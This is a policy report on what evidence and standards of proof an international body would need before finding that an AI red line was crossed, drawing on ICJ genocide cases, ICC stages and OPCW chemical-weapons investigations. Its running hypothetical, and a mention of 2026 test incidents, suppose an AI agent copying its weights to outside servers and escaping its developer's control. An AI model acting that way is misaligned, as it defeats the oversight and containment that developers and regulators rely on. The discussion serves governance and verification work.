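# Standards of proof for declaring that an AI red line was crossed

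## What a finding of breach must establish

An AI red line is an agreed ban on a specified behaviour or use of artificial intelligence. Campaigners and researchers have proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves, break into computers or help someone build a biological weapon. If states adopt such rules, one of them will sooner or later accuse another state or a company based there of breaking one. A body with the authority to do so must then decide whether to issue a finding of breach, which is a formal statement that a state or developer crossed the line.

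Whether to declare that an AI red line was crossed depends on how convincing the evidence has to be and which kinds of evidence can meet that standard. No treaty settles either question for AI. International courts, chemical-weapons inspectors and nuclear inspectors have had to settle both in their own fields, and the AI evaluations and incident investigations of 2025 and 2026 provide early examples of the technical evidence an AI case would involve.

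### What the proposals would prohibit

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on both uses and behaviours. A use is something a person does with a system, such as mass surveillance of public spaces, while a behaviour is something the system must never do, even on instruction. The post supports the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations asked governments in September 2025 to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026.

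Proposed red lines vary a good deal. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a Forum council, lists nine candidate behaviours, including self-replication: "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves." It adds that listing a behaviour does not mean Russell and his co-authors want it in regulation. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. The Red Cross wants a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

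Small differences in wording change what an accuser has to prove. The OECD post describes self-replication as a system copying or improving itself without human approval. A system that retrained itself on its own server would cross that line but not the Forum's. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) polled 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* and defined a red line as a threshold of unacceptable capability, regardless of the safeguards around the model. Under that definition, an accuser would not have to prove that the model had ever copied itself. They also warn that no definition of "red line" is universally accepted.

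The OECD post treats self-replication as easier to define than "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That seems right, but drafters still have to specify what counts as a copy. An AI agent consists of a model and a program that lets the model act through software tools. Suppose the agent copies only the program and its passwords to an outside server, and the copied program keeps calling the model on the developer's own computers. If the drafters didn't specify whether this counts as self-replication, no amount of evidence will settle whether the agent has copied itself.

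### The state of red-line diplomacy in late 2026

No binding international agreement both sets AI red lines and provides a procedure for declaring a breach. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI concerns compatibility with human rights and leaves each party to assess whether a use calls for a moratorium or ban. The EU AI Act prohibits certain uses, such as social scoring, but only within the EU.

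In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page, nonbinding "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by someone whose team negotiated enforceable security agreements for the US committee that screens foreign investment, notes that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A company could therefore adopt none of them without contradicting what it signed.

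The United States and China have a dialogue on AI but, so far, no published rule. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover testing practices and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two governments then described the result differently. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent spoke of human involvement in military decisions, while China's state news agency spoke of keeping AI in general under human control. A civilian laboratory that lost control of an agent would violate the understanding China described but not the one Bessent described. Trump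 announced "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The United Nations track has more proposals but less consent from the states that matter most. In September twenty-two leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, which asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. It is not binding, specifies no thresholds and was not signed by the United States, China, Britain or France, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Days later Singapore proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Negotiations on it have not begun. As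 of 23 November, legislators from 36 countries were still urging the General Assembly to start them, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

The General Assembly holds an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The United States has called both the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI an overreach, and in February it voted against appointing the panel, losing 117 to 2, according to United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The European Union joined the United States in objecting to a November draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the count as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. States this divided over who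 should host the discussion are unlikely to agree soon on who may declare a breach.

Until there is an agreed red line, the nearest substitutes are domestic law and the companies' own policies. Participants at a December 2025 meeting of 76 experts proposed that regulators check whether developers follow their published safety frameworks, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*.

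### An example case

Suppose States A and B have joined an agreement that bars any AI system from copying itself to computers outside its developer's control without human approval. State A accuses a developer in State B of running an agent that copied itself in this way during an internal test.

State A's evidence is a set of files on rented servers at a hosting company in its territory. It claims that the files are the agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer holds the logs of the test, the staff messages from that week and the model itself. It replies that if the files are its own, an engineer put them there as a backup. State B supports the developer. This report refers to the dispute as the example case.

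### Four questions and who answers them

The accusation contains four questions, which often get a single answer when they need four.

| Question | In the example case | Who usually answers |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Did the agent's weights reach the outside servers, and what sent them there? | Inspectors, accident investigators, fact-finding missions |
| Who is responsible? | Did this developer run the agent, and does State B answer for the developer? | Investigators with a mandate to attribute, prosecutors, courts |
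| Does it breach the rule? | Was this copying "without human approval"? | A court or tribunal, or the treaty's governing organ |
| What should follow? | A warning, a suspension, sanctions, nothing | Member states acting together, the UN Security Council, national governments |

The destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 raised all four questions. The Dutch Safety Board reported in 2015 that a Buk surface-to-air missile had brought the aircraft down, but did not assign blame. In 2018 a joint team of police and prosecutors traced the launcher to a Russian brigade. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization held in 2025 that Russia had breached the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, and treated reparation as a further matter. The European Union had tightened sanctions on Russia within weeks of the crash, before any of these bodies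 reported. The last question can therefore be answered first, which is a good reason to keep its answer from influencing the others.

A body that both establishes the facts and chooses the punishment has a motive to distort its findings, either to justify a response it wants or to avoid one it fears. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons separates its fact-finding from its member states' decisions on non-compliance.

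As a rule, international law does not treat a private company's acts as acts of the state where it is based. Even if State A proved exactly what a developer based in State B had run on a hosting company's servers, it would have no case against State B unless it also showed that State B directed the developer or failed in its own duty to supervise it. Evidence of a failure to supervise is in a regulator's files rather than with the hosting company.

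### Standard, burden, admissibility, weight

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a body accepts a claim. Common-law courts, for example, require a civil claim to be more likely true than not, and a criminal charge to be proven beyond reasonable doubt. The same evidence could therefore meet the civil standard but not the criminal one.

The burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. If the files are inconclusive, the developer wins when State A bears the burden and loses when the developer bears it. Discussions of red lines tend to blur this point. The OECD post would require developers to prove before deployment that their systems will stay within the line, and concedes that for many current language models they probably cannot. That may be a sensible condition for permission to deploy, but applying it to accusations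 after the fact would lead to a finding of breach against nearly every accused developer.

Evidence is admissible if a body may consider it at all, and its weight is how much it should influence the body's finding. Say State A's intelligence service got the files by breaking into the hosting company. A strict court might refuse to consider them, while a more permissive one would consider them and then ask whether the service could have altered them. International tribunals generally admit most evidence and argue about how much weight to give it.

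### The claim decides the proof

State A might be making any of three claims.

State A might allege a specific event, such as an agent copying itself to a server. It would then have to show that the files are the model's weights, that the agent's own actions put them on the server, and that no human approved the copying. A file comparison can come close to settling the first point. The second requires a trail of recorded commands. The third requires proving a negative, and most of the relevant records belong to the accused. However, State A needs to prove only one instance, so it doesn't need statistics about how often the agent does such things.

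The claim might instead be that the agent could copy itself, not that it did. Evidence from outside servers then matters little, and the natural evidence is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A success shows that the model can do it with the tools and permissions the testers supplied. A failure shows less, since the model might have succeeded with better tools. Schuett and colleagues found broad agreement that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to judge. Proof that an agent copied itself also establishes that it could, but the reverse does not hold.

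State A might instead allege that the developer acted knowingly. Even perfect evidence from the servers would not prove what the developer knew. State A would need messages, witnesses or circumstances from which knowledge can be inferred. It would also have to specify whether the developer knew that the agent was copying itself at that moment, or only that it could and that the safeguards were off. Drafters can avoid these problems by defining the breach so that it does not depend on knowledge. Knowledge would then matter only to the response.

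Drafters can also move the line to something easier to observe. The Future Society's record of one meeting includes a proposal to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them. An inspector could check permission settings for a breach without having to prove that a model had copied itself, but the rule would also prohibit many harmless arrangements. This approach doesn't work for some lines, such as one against psychological manipulation, where harm is delayed and varies from person to person. Several participants at the meeting argued that insisting on quantifiable evidence before acting on manipulation could leave the harm permanently unaddressed.

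### How far one piece of evidence should move the finding

The prior probability is the chance that a breach happened, before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if a breach happened than if it did not. Together they give the posterior probability, which is the chance that a breach happened, given the new evidence.

Assume, purely for illustration, a prior of 2% in the example case, and a forensic test that flags 90% of real breaches and wrongly flags 5% of cases with no breach. The test comes back positive. It is tempting to read the 5% error rate as 95% certainty, and that is badly wrong. Among 1,000 such cases, 20 are breaches and the test flags 18 of them. Of the 980 innocent cases it flags 49. That makes 67 alarms, of which 18 are real:

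(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, so the test raises the odds that the accusation is true from 1:49 to 18:49. A good test has raised the probability more than thirteenfold, but the accusation is still more likely false than true. Reaching 95% from the same starting point would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 930.

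The conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and people can reasonably disagree about it. With a prior of 20% instead, the same positive result gives a probability of 82%. One could base the prior on all agents in internal tests, or only on those that a foreign government has singled out, presumably for a reason. The incidents of 2026, in which agents under test reached outside systems, make a containment failure more plausible, but they are weaker evidence of self-copying in particular.

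The likelihood ratio also depends on which rival account State A's is compared with. Finding genuine weights on a rented server would be very strong evidence against a claim that nothing left the developer's computers. But the developer says that an engineer made a backup, which would leave the same files in the same place. The files are about equally likely under that account and State A's, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1, however carefully anyone authenticates them. A log entry showing that the transfer command came from the agent's process, at an hour when no engineer was connected, would distinguish the two accounts.

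## Standards of proof in international courts

If State A took its accusation to a court, it would most likely be the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. The ICJ has no fixed standard of proof. Its judges decide in each case how convincing the evidence has to be, and they require more convincing evidence for more serious accusations.

Only states can appear before the ICJ, so State A would have to sue State B rather than the developer. It would also need State B's consent, which states often give in advance through a treaty clause. Without such a clause in the AI agreement, the dispute might never reach the Court.

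### From "sufficient" to "fully conclusive"

In ordinary disputes the judges look for evidence that is "sufficient" or "convincing". In *Oil Platforms*, a case Iran brought against the United States, the US evidence fell short of this standard. The US Navy had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The United States claimed self-defence, blaming Iran for a missile that hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine that damaged an American warship. In 2003 the Court found the evidence on the missile insufficient. On the mine, the United States showed that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian stock, which the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The Court rejected the self-defence argument, but it also rejected Iran's claim because the attacks had not interrupted any trade protected by Iran's treaty with the United States.

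The serial numbers showed whose mines were in the area but not who laid the one the ship struck. Similarly, in the example case, matching weights on a rented server would show whose model it was but not who put it there.

In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the Democratic Republic of the Congo proved that Uganda had invaded and that Ugandan soldiers had abused civilians and looted minerals. It did not prove that Uganda controlled a rebel group it had trained, or that the looting was government policy. Uganda was still responsible for the looting because a state is responsible for what its soldiers do. The judges were wary of material that a party had prepared for the lawsuit and of claims resting on a single source, according to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). They preferred accounts given at the time by people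 with direct knowledge, and gave particular weight to admissions that hurt the party making them. Under that approach, a message in which the developer's engineer admits that the agent escaped would carry more weight than an expert report that State A commissioned for the trial.

The ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence for what it calls charges of exceptional gravity. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), it said this meant it must be fully convinced both that genocide took place and that Serbia was responsible for it. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argues in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this is in practice the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks the judges avoided that phrase because it belongs to criminal trials.

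Bosnia claimed that Serbia had committed genocide throughout the war of 1992 to 1995. The judges found genocide only at Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995, and they did not accept that Serbia controlled the army's actions there. The complicity claim failed because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia's leaders knew of the decision to commit genocide while they were still supplying the army.

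Bosnia did win its claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide. For that claim the Court required a "high level of certainty" appropriate to the seriousness of the accusation, but Bosnia had to show only that Serbia's leaders should have known of a serious risk and did not use the influence they had. An accuser who cannot prove that a state took part in a breach may therefore still be able to prove that the state failed to prevent it.

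In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the International Court of Justice dismissed Croatia's genocide claim and Serbia's counter-claim because neither state had proved intent. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part. Perpetrators seldom record that intent, so judges infer it from conduct, but only if it is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". Both sides had killed civilians, but the court thought the Serb forces' conduct was also consistent with an aim of driving Croats out.

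Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, warns that debate about these cases conflates the standard of proof, the rule of inference, and the question of whether intent means purpose or knowledge. The standard of proof determines how sure the judges must be, and the rule of inference determines when circumstantial evidence can make them that sure. A court could relax the rule of inference without mentioning the standard, and critics accuse the ICJ of doing this in its most recent genocide judgment.

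### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), delivered on 19 November, was the first judgment to hold a state responsible for committing genocide. In August 2017, an armed group from the mainly Muslim Rohingya minority attacked at least 30 security posts in western Myanmar. The army began what it called clearance operations the same day. The judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026).

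The Gambia is in West Africa and was not a victim. The Court ruled in 2022 that every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in seeing others comply with it (Mail & Guardian, *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling*, 2026). If an AI agreement created the same kind of shared obligation, a state with no connection to the servers could bring the example case.

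The Court applied different standards to different parts of the dispute. The table combines Aceris Law's account of the standards with the votes reported in *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unsigned guide to the judgment.

| Claim against Myanmar | Standard | Result | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| It committed genocide | Fully conclusive evidence | Upheld | 9–6 |
| It publicly incited genocide | Fully conclusive evidence | Rejected | 14–1 |
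| It failed to prevent genocide | High certainty, suited to the seriousness | Upheld | 9–6 |
| It failed to punish genocide | High certainty, suited to the seriousness | Upheld | 11–4 |

The lower standard did not win The Gambia any more votes on its prevention claim. This is probably because a state cannot fail to prevent a genocide that never happened, so a judge who rejected the main claim had little reason to uphold the prevention claim. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this problem by making poor supervision a breach whether or not an agent copied itself.

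#### How the circumstantial evidence met the test

The judges considered witness testimony, satellite images and UN reports together. One UN fact-finding mission had applied the usual standard of such bodies, "reasonable grounds to believe", which requires enough reliable information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe a claim. The Court was cautious about the mission's findings because of this standard but judged its methods rigorous. Another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), had collected evidence to the criminal standard. According to the IIMM's case summary, *ICJ*, it provided 40 witness statements and nine analytical reports, and the judges gave considerable weight to the statements and six of the reports.

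The judges gave no weight to any outside body's legal conclusions. An AI inspectorate working to the lower standard could therefore supply a court with facts, but the court would give no weight to its opinion that a developer had crossed the red line.

The Gambia had no express evidence of an intent to destroy the Rohingya. The judges inferred it from the killings, sexual violence, attacks on children and burning of villages. They also relied on the background to these acts, namely years of discrimination, hate speech organised by the military, and earlier operations. Some of this conduct is not genocide even when a state commits it deliberately, but Akin explains that the Court used it to show the purpose behind the killings.

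Myanmar offered three other explanations for the violence, including counter-insurgency and collective punishment. The Court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, answered that executions, attacks on babies and the methodical burning of villages "are not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations" (WGCU, *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya*, 2026). The majority also rejected collective punishment as an explanation, because the violence "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population" (Regan, *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*).

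Expulsion was harder to exclude, and the case for only one reasonable inference looks weakest here. Soldiers had shot at people who were already fleeing, and Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* argues that a policy of driving the Rohingya out would not explain this. But shooting at people as they flee is also a way to stop them from coming back, and the resettlement of other communities on their land fits expulsion well.

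The majority also ruled that an intent to destroy can coexist with other aims. An army that wants to defeat insurgents or seize land may also want to destroy a people, so proof of a military aim is not a defence in itself. Earlier judgments had treated an aim to expel as a reason to doubt an aim to destroy, according to taz's *Maßstäbe für Völkermord*. The accuser still has to show that the other aim alone could not reasonably explain the conduct.

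#### What the dissenters disputed

The six dissenting judges accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but argued in their joint opinion that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the conduct. Akin reports that they also accused the majority of weakening the test by accumulating background material. Such material is open to criticism because discrimination and hate speech make both genocide and expulsion more likely, so they do little to distinguish between the two.

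Milanovic finds some truth in the complaint. In an earlier EJIL: Talk! post, he wrote that the Court had kept its strict tests but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than before, an approach he considers legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, are more critical because they think the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Before the judgment, by contrast, Opinio Juris (2026) had argued that the Court's tests were designed to make findings of genocide rare.

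Myanmar's spokeswoman called the decision unfair because not all 15 judges agreed, according to Outlook India's *Myanmar Calls ICJ Genocide Ruling ‘Unfair’*. The ICJ decides by majority, so this is not a legal objection. But it is awkward to hold that only one inference is reasonable when six experienced judges consider another one reasonable. States could require a two-thirds majority for the gravest AI findings. Under that rule, The Gambia would have needed ten of the 15 judges and would have lost. Whether the rule would be an improvement depends on how much worse a false finding is than a missed breach.

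#### The order to preserve evidence

In January 2020 the ICJ ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence of the alleged genocide (*The Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2020). The 2026 judgment found that Myanmar had breached this order. Such a breach is separate from the main accusation, so a state can win on the main accusation and still be in breach for failing to preserve evidence.

State A would want a similar order at once, covering the developer's logs, messages and model. The Gambia waited more than ten weeks for its order, although the Court requires only a plausible claim at that stage rather than proof. If the developer routinely deleted its logs after 30 days, most of the relevant logs would be gone after a wait that long.

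### The International Criminal Court's ladder

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It could not try a developer as a company or State B as a state. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, is useful here because it specifies the standard of proof for each stage of a case.

| Stage | Standard | What the judges may then do |
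|---|---|---|
| Arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe | Order the suspect's arrest |
| Confirmation of charges | Substantial grounds to believe | Send the case to trial |
| Verdict | Beyond reasonable doubt | Convict |

The prosecution of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, shows why the stage of a case matters. In 2009 the judges issued a warrant for his arrest but left out genocide, because an intent to destroy was not the only reasonable conclusion from the prosecutor's evidence. The appeals judges reversed this in 2010. They held that requiring the prosecutor to exclude every other reasonable conclusion meant applying the standard for a conviction at the warrant stage. A second warrant, issued that July, included genocide.

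Passing an early stage is weak evidence that a case will end in conviction. ICC judges found substantial grounds to send Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, to trial in 2014. They acquitted him in 2019 after the prosecution had presented its evidence, without needing to hear his defence.

The International Criminal Court requires more proof as a case advances, while the International Court of Justice requires more for graver accusations. An AI agreement could do both. Reasonable grounds might justify inspecting a developer's servers, while a public finding that a state had deliberately released an agent would require fully conclusive evidence.

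### Is an undefined standard a defect?

The ICJ has never attached a probability to any of its standards of proof. It also hasn't explained how "sufficient" differs from "convincing", or how far either falls below "fully conclusive". The judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* has 646 paragraphs, of which one covers the standard of proof and 49 cover the weight of the various kinds of evidence.

Two of the Court's judges made this criticism in *Oil Platforms*. Rosalyn Higgins wrote that parties could learn little from past cases beyond the general idea that graver charges need stronger evidence. Thomas Buergenthal objected that the Court had called the American evidence insufficient without saying what would have been enough. A state that does not know the standard can't tell whether to sue, settle or keep investigating. Judges can also raise or lower an unstated standard without having to defend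 the change.

Defenders reply that a flexible standard of proof suits the states that use the Court. Its cases can concern anything from a river boundary to a massacre, and its judges come from legal traditions that describe proof differently. In many civil-law systems, judges decide whether they are personally convinced, without the common law's separate standards for civil and criminal cases. Governments might also be less willing to accept the Court's jurisdiction if it applied one rigid rule to every dispute.

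That is a reasonable defence of a court that hears every kind of dispute, but it is much weaker for an AI agreement. Such an agreement would cover a few specified prohibitions, and its drafters can partly foresee the likely evidence. They could write the standard into the text, as the drafters of the Rome Statute did. They should at least say which claims need more proof than others. They need not choose a percentage, since two judges can agree on 95% and still disagree about whether the evidence reaches it.

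### The standard for the example case

If the agreement did not set a standard of proof, the ICJ would have to decide how grave the accusation was. The Myanmar judgment binds only the two parties, as Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* notes, though judges in later cases may follow its reasoning. Milanovic believes the fully conclusive standard also covers war crimes and crimes against humanity, but Judge Hilary Charlesworth disagrees. Neither view helps much in deciding which standard would apply to an AI agent that copied itself but did no damage.

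State B would argue that the highest standard applies because states adopt red lines out of fear of a catastrophe, which makes an accusation of crossing one exceptionally grave. Campaigners who describe every breach as a threat to humanity would strengthen that argument. State A's better answer is that the Court should judge gravity by the alleged conduct, and failing to supervise a company is far less grave than committing an atrocity.

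The standard would then probably depend on which claim State A brought:

- For a claim that State B failed to supervise the developer, with no harm done, "convincing" evidence would probably be enough.
- If the copied agent had gone on to cause deaths, the judges might ask for the "high level of certainty" that they required on prevention in *Bosnia*.
- A claim that State B ordered the release of an agent to attack others would probably need fully conclusive evidence. If the Court followed *Bosnia*, this would apply to State B's responsibility as well as to the release itself.

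If State A has only the matching files, it should lose under all of these standards, because the files fit the developer's story of a backup equally well. A log tying the transfer to the agent might well be convincing. For the evidence to be fully conclusive, State A would also have to rule out that someone had altered the log or run the transfer under the agent's account.

### Inferring what the developer knew

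A court can infer knowledge from circumstances, as the ICJ did in *Corfu Channel* (1949) when it concluded that Albania knew of mines in its waters. Knowledge is usually easier to infer than a purpose to destroy. In the Myanmar case, the Court counted a killing as intentional if the killer knew that death was a likely consequence, as Aceris Law explains. Under a red line, a developer could similarly be considered to act knowingly if it knew that copying was likely and let the agent run.

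Suppose the developer's monitoring system sent an alert two hours into the test, and an engineer opened it, replied "leave it running" and kept the agent's network access on. Carelessness would then be a poor explanation. The engineer's wish to finish the test doesn't show ignorance of the risk, since people often knowingly accept a risk for another goal. If nobody had opened the alert, carelessness would be a reasonable explanation, so the claim of knowledge would fail under the strict rule for genocidal intent.

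An AI tribunal need not adopt so strict a rule for ordinary knowledge. Even under a looser rule, it would have to decide whose knowledge counts. The engineer's reply shows what one employee knew. State A would need more evidence to show that the company's managers knew, and still more to show that State B did. State A would not have to prove State B's knowledge if the duty applied whenever a government *should* have known of the risk. It could then rely on earlier incident reports in the regulator's files, without proving that any official had read them.

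## How chemical and nuclear inspectors reach conclusions

Courts rely on evidence from the parties, but inspectors gather their own and leave others to decide what to do about it. The two inspectorates with the longest records are the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. At both, inspectors report facts and member states vote on whether there was a breach.

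### From a chemical attack to a vote

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but reports of chemical attacks there continued. The OPCW came to handle these reports in three stages. Its Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, investigates whether anyone used chemical weapons. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in 2019, investigates who used them. Member states then decide on non-compliance through a 41-member Executive Council and a conference of all parties.

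The IIT can take up an incident only if the Fact-Finding Mission has already found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. In June 2019, 33 incidents met this condition, and the IIT shortlisted nine of them, partly because reliable information about them already existed. The lack of an IIT finding on the others is therefore not evidence of who was or wasn't responsible.

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) examined three attacks in its first report (OPCW, 2020). They took place in March 2017 in Ltamenah, a Syrian town that insurgents then held. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had already concluded that sarin, a nerve agent, was "very likely" used on 24 March and "more than likely" on 30 March, and that chlorine was "very likely" used at the hospital on 25 March. The mission did not name a perpetrator. The IIT concluded that Syrian air force jets had dropped the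 sarin bombs and that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder through the hospital roof.

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) uses a standard of "reasonable grounds", the same prudent-person test that the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar applied. The OPCW compares this to the International Criminal Court's standard for an arrest warrant. Reporting an IIT conclusion as a conviction therefore overstates it.

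However, the IIT claimed more than this standard requires. It described its conclusions as the only ones that could reasonably explain the information it had. The al-Bashir appeal made clear that this is a test for convictions. If the IIT did exclude the alternatives, its finding meets a higher standard than the one it adopted. Outsiders cannot fully check whether it did, because only member states can read the classified annex on the sarin analysis.

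The IIT also wrote that it has no authority to make final findings of non-compliance. This limit matters little in practice for chemical weapons, because the Convention bans their use in all circumstances, so a state that used them has broken it. The limit would matter more in the example case, because even if inspectors established that the agent copied itself, someone would still have to decide whether an engineer's general permission to "use any server you need" counted as human approval.

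### Testing the rival accounts of Ltamenah

Syria refused to cooperate, and the IIT could not visit the site. The team chose not to draw any inference from the refusal. It interviewed 20 people, collected videos, satellite images, flight data and information from 16 states, and looked for separate sources that supported each other. For the attack of 30 March, for example, an early-warning network and other sources reported that a Su-22 jet had left Shayrat airbase shortly beforehand. Becker-Jakob (2019), in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, considers that the OPCW made up for missing site visits by cross-checking sources in this way and by describing its methods openly.

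The IIT began with four scenarios. In the first three, someone had brought chemical weapons to the site on the ground, dropped them from the air, or launched them in some other way. In the fourth, there had been no chemical attack, and someone had added chemicals to the remains of a conventional weapon to blame the other side. Syria and its allies had often alleged such staging.

Some of the evidence did not help distinguish between these scenarios. The crater from 30 March was too small for a bomb full of explosive, which fits a chemical bomb, but the IIT acknowledged that a carefully measured charge on the ground could have made a similar crater. The crater's likelihood ratio between a chemical bomb and a ground charge was therefore close to 1.

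The bomb fragments were more useful. The fuze had the damage that a fuze normally suffers on impact, and munitions specialists concluded that each way of staging the attack with an empty bomb would have damaged it differently. Investigators also opened two intact filling plugs, with considerable difficulty, and found chemicals inside that matched the Syrian way of making sarin. Anyone staging the attack would have had to get those chemicals into the closed plugs without leaving a trace.

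The match relied on reference samples. Syria made sarin by combining two components, and the OPCW had samples of one of them, DF, from Syria's declared stockpile. Three laboratories analysed five of these samples. One laboratory then made sarin from two of them, and from DF of its own. The chemicals in these experiments correlated strongly with those from Ltamenah. An AI inspectorate could make a similar comparison if developers had to deposit a digital fingerprint of each model's weights before running the model.

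The IIT still had to consider whether insurgents had captured Syrian sarin or bombs. Syria had weakened that explanation by insisting that its stockpile was always under its full control, and that it had destroyed or converted all its M4000 bombs, the relevant type, by November 2013. A developer that insists nobody could have stolen its model would similarly weaken any later claim that a thief had run it.

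The IIT also considered whether insurgents had planted old, contaminated fragments from a Syrian test range. It learned that Syria had tested the M4000 there with sulfur mustard rather than sarin, which is a strong objection to this theory. It also argued that a group capable of such an elaborate deception would have secured the fragments for independent sampling and publicised the attack more widely. This argument is weaker, because people who plan one part of an operation well can still bungle the rest.

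The chlorine finding had less support than the sarin findings. Chlorine has many civilian uses, and no single chemical proves that someone released it as a gas. A medical expert could not conclude with high confidence from the symptoms alone that chlorine had caused them. The IIT relied more on witnesses, damage consistent with a cylinder falling through the roof, and the Syrian government's opponents having no aircraft in the area. It declined to say who in the chain of command had ordered any of the three attacks.

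Both kinds of finding nevertheless carry the same label, "reasonable grounds". An earlier joint OPCW-UN team graded its evidence as "overwhelming", "substantial" or "sufficient", as The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains. With a scale like that, member states would have known that the sarin case was the stronger one.

The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 gave the OPCW's IIT full access to Syria for the first time. For its fifth report, on a 2016 chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and found nothing concrete to support the former government's account (OPCW, 2026). It still reported "reasonable grounds", so readers cannot tell from the label whether access made the investigators more certain.

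In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reported that some were aerial bombs matching those used at Ltamenah. If so, Syria's claim to have disposed of all such bombs was false. The discovery makes the IIT's account more plausible, though it doesn't show who dropped a bomb in 2017.

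### Designated laboratories and split samples

The OPCW sends samples from investigations to designated laboratories run by member states. To become designated, a laboratory must repeatedly identify unknown chemicals correctly in the OPCW's proficiency tests. It loses the status if its results deteriorate.

Inspectors usually divide a sample into portions and seal them. The OPCW's own laboratory sends portions to at least two designated laboratories, along with control samples whose contents it knows. The analysts do not know which samples are controls, so the OPCW can detect an error if a laboratory reports sarin in a clean one. In an ordinary inspection, the inspected state may keep a portion and run its own test.

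Splitting a sample between two laboratories greatly reduces false results caused by laboratory error, but not those caused by earlier contamination. Suppose each laboratory wrongly reports a chemical in 2% of clean samples, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong about the same clean sample only 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,500. But if someone has contaminated 1% of clean samples before the inspectors divide them, both laboratories will correctly detect a chemical that was not there originally. The overall rate of false results will then be about 1%, and adding more laboratories will barely lower it.

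At Ltamenah, local people had collected and stored samples before the OPCW received them. The IIT interviewed people about how they had handled the samples but could not supervise the handling, which is why the closed filling plugs mattered so much.

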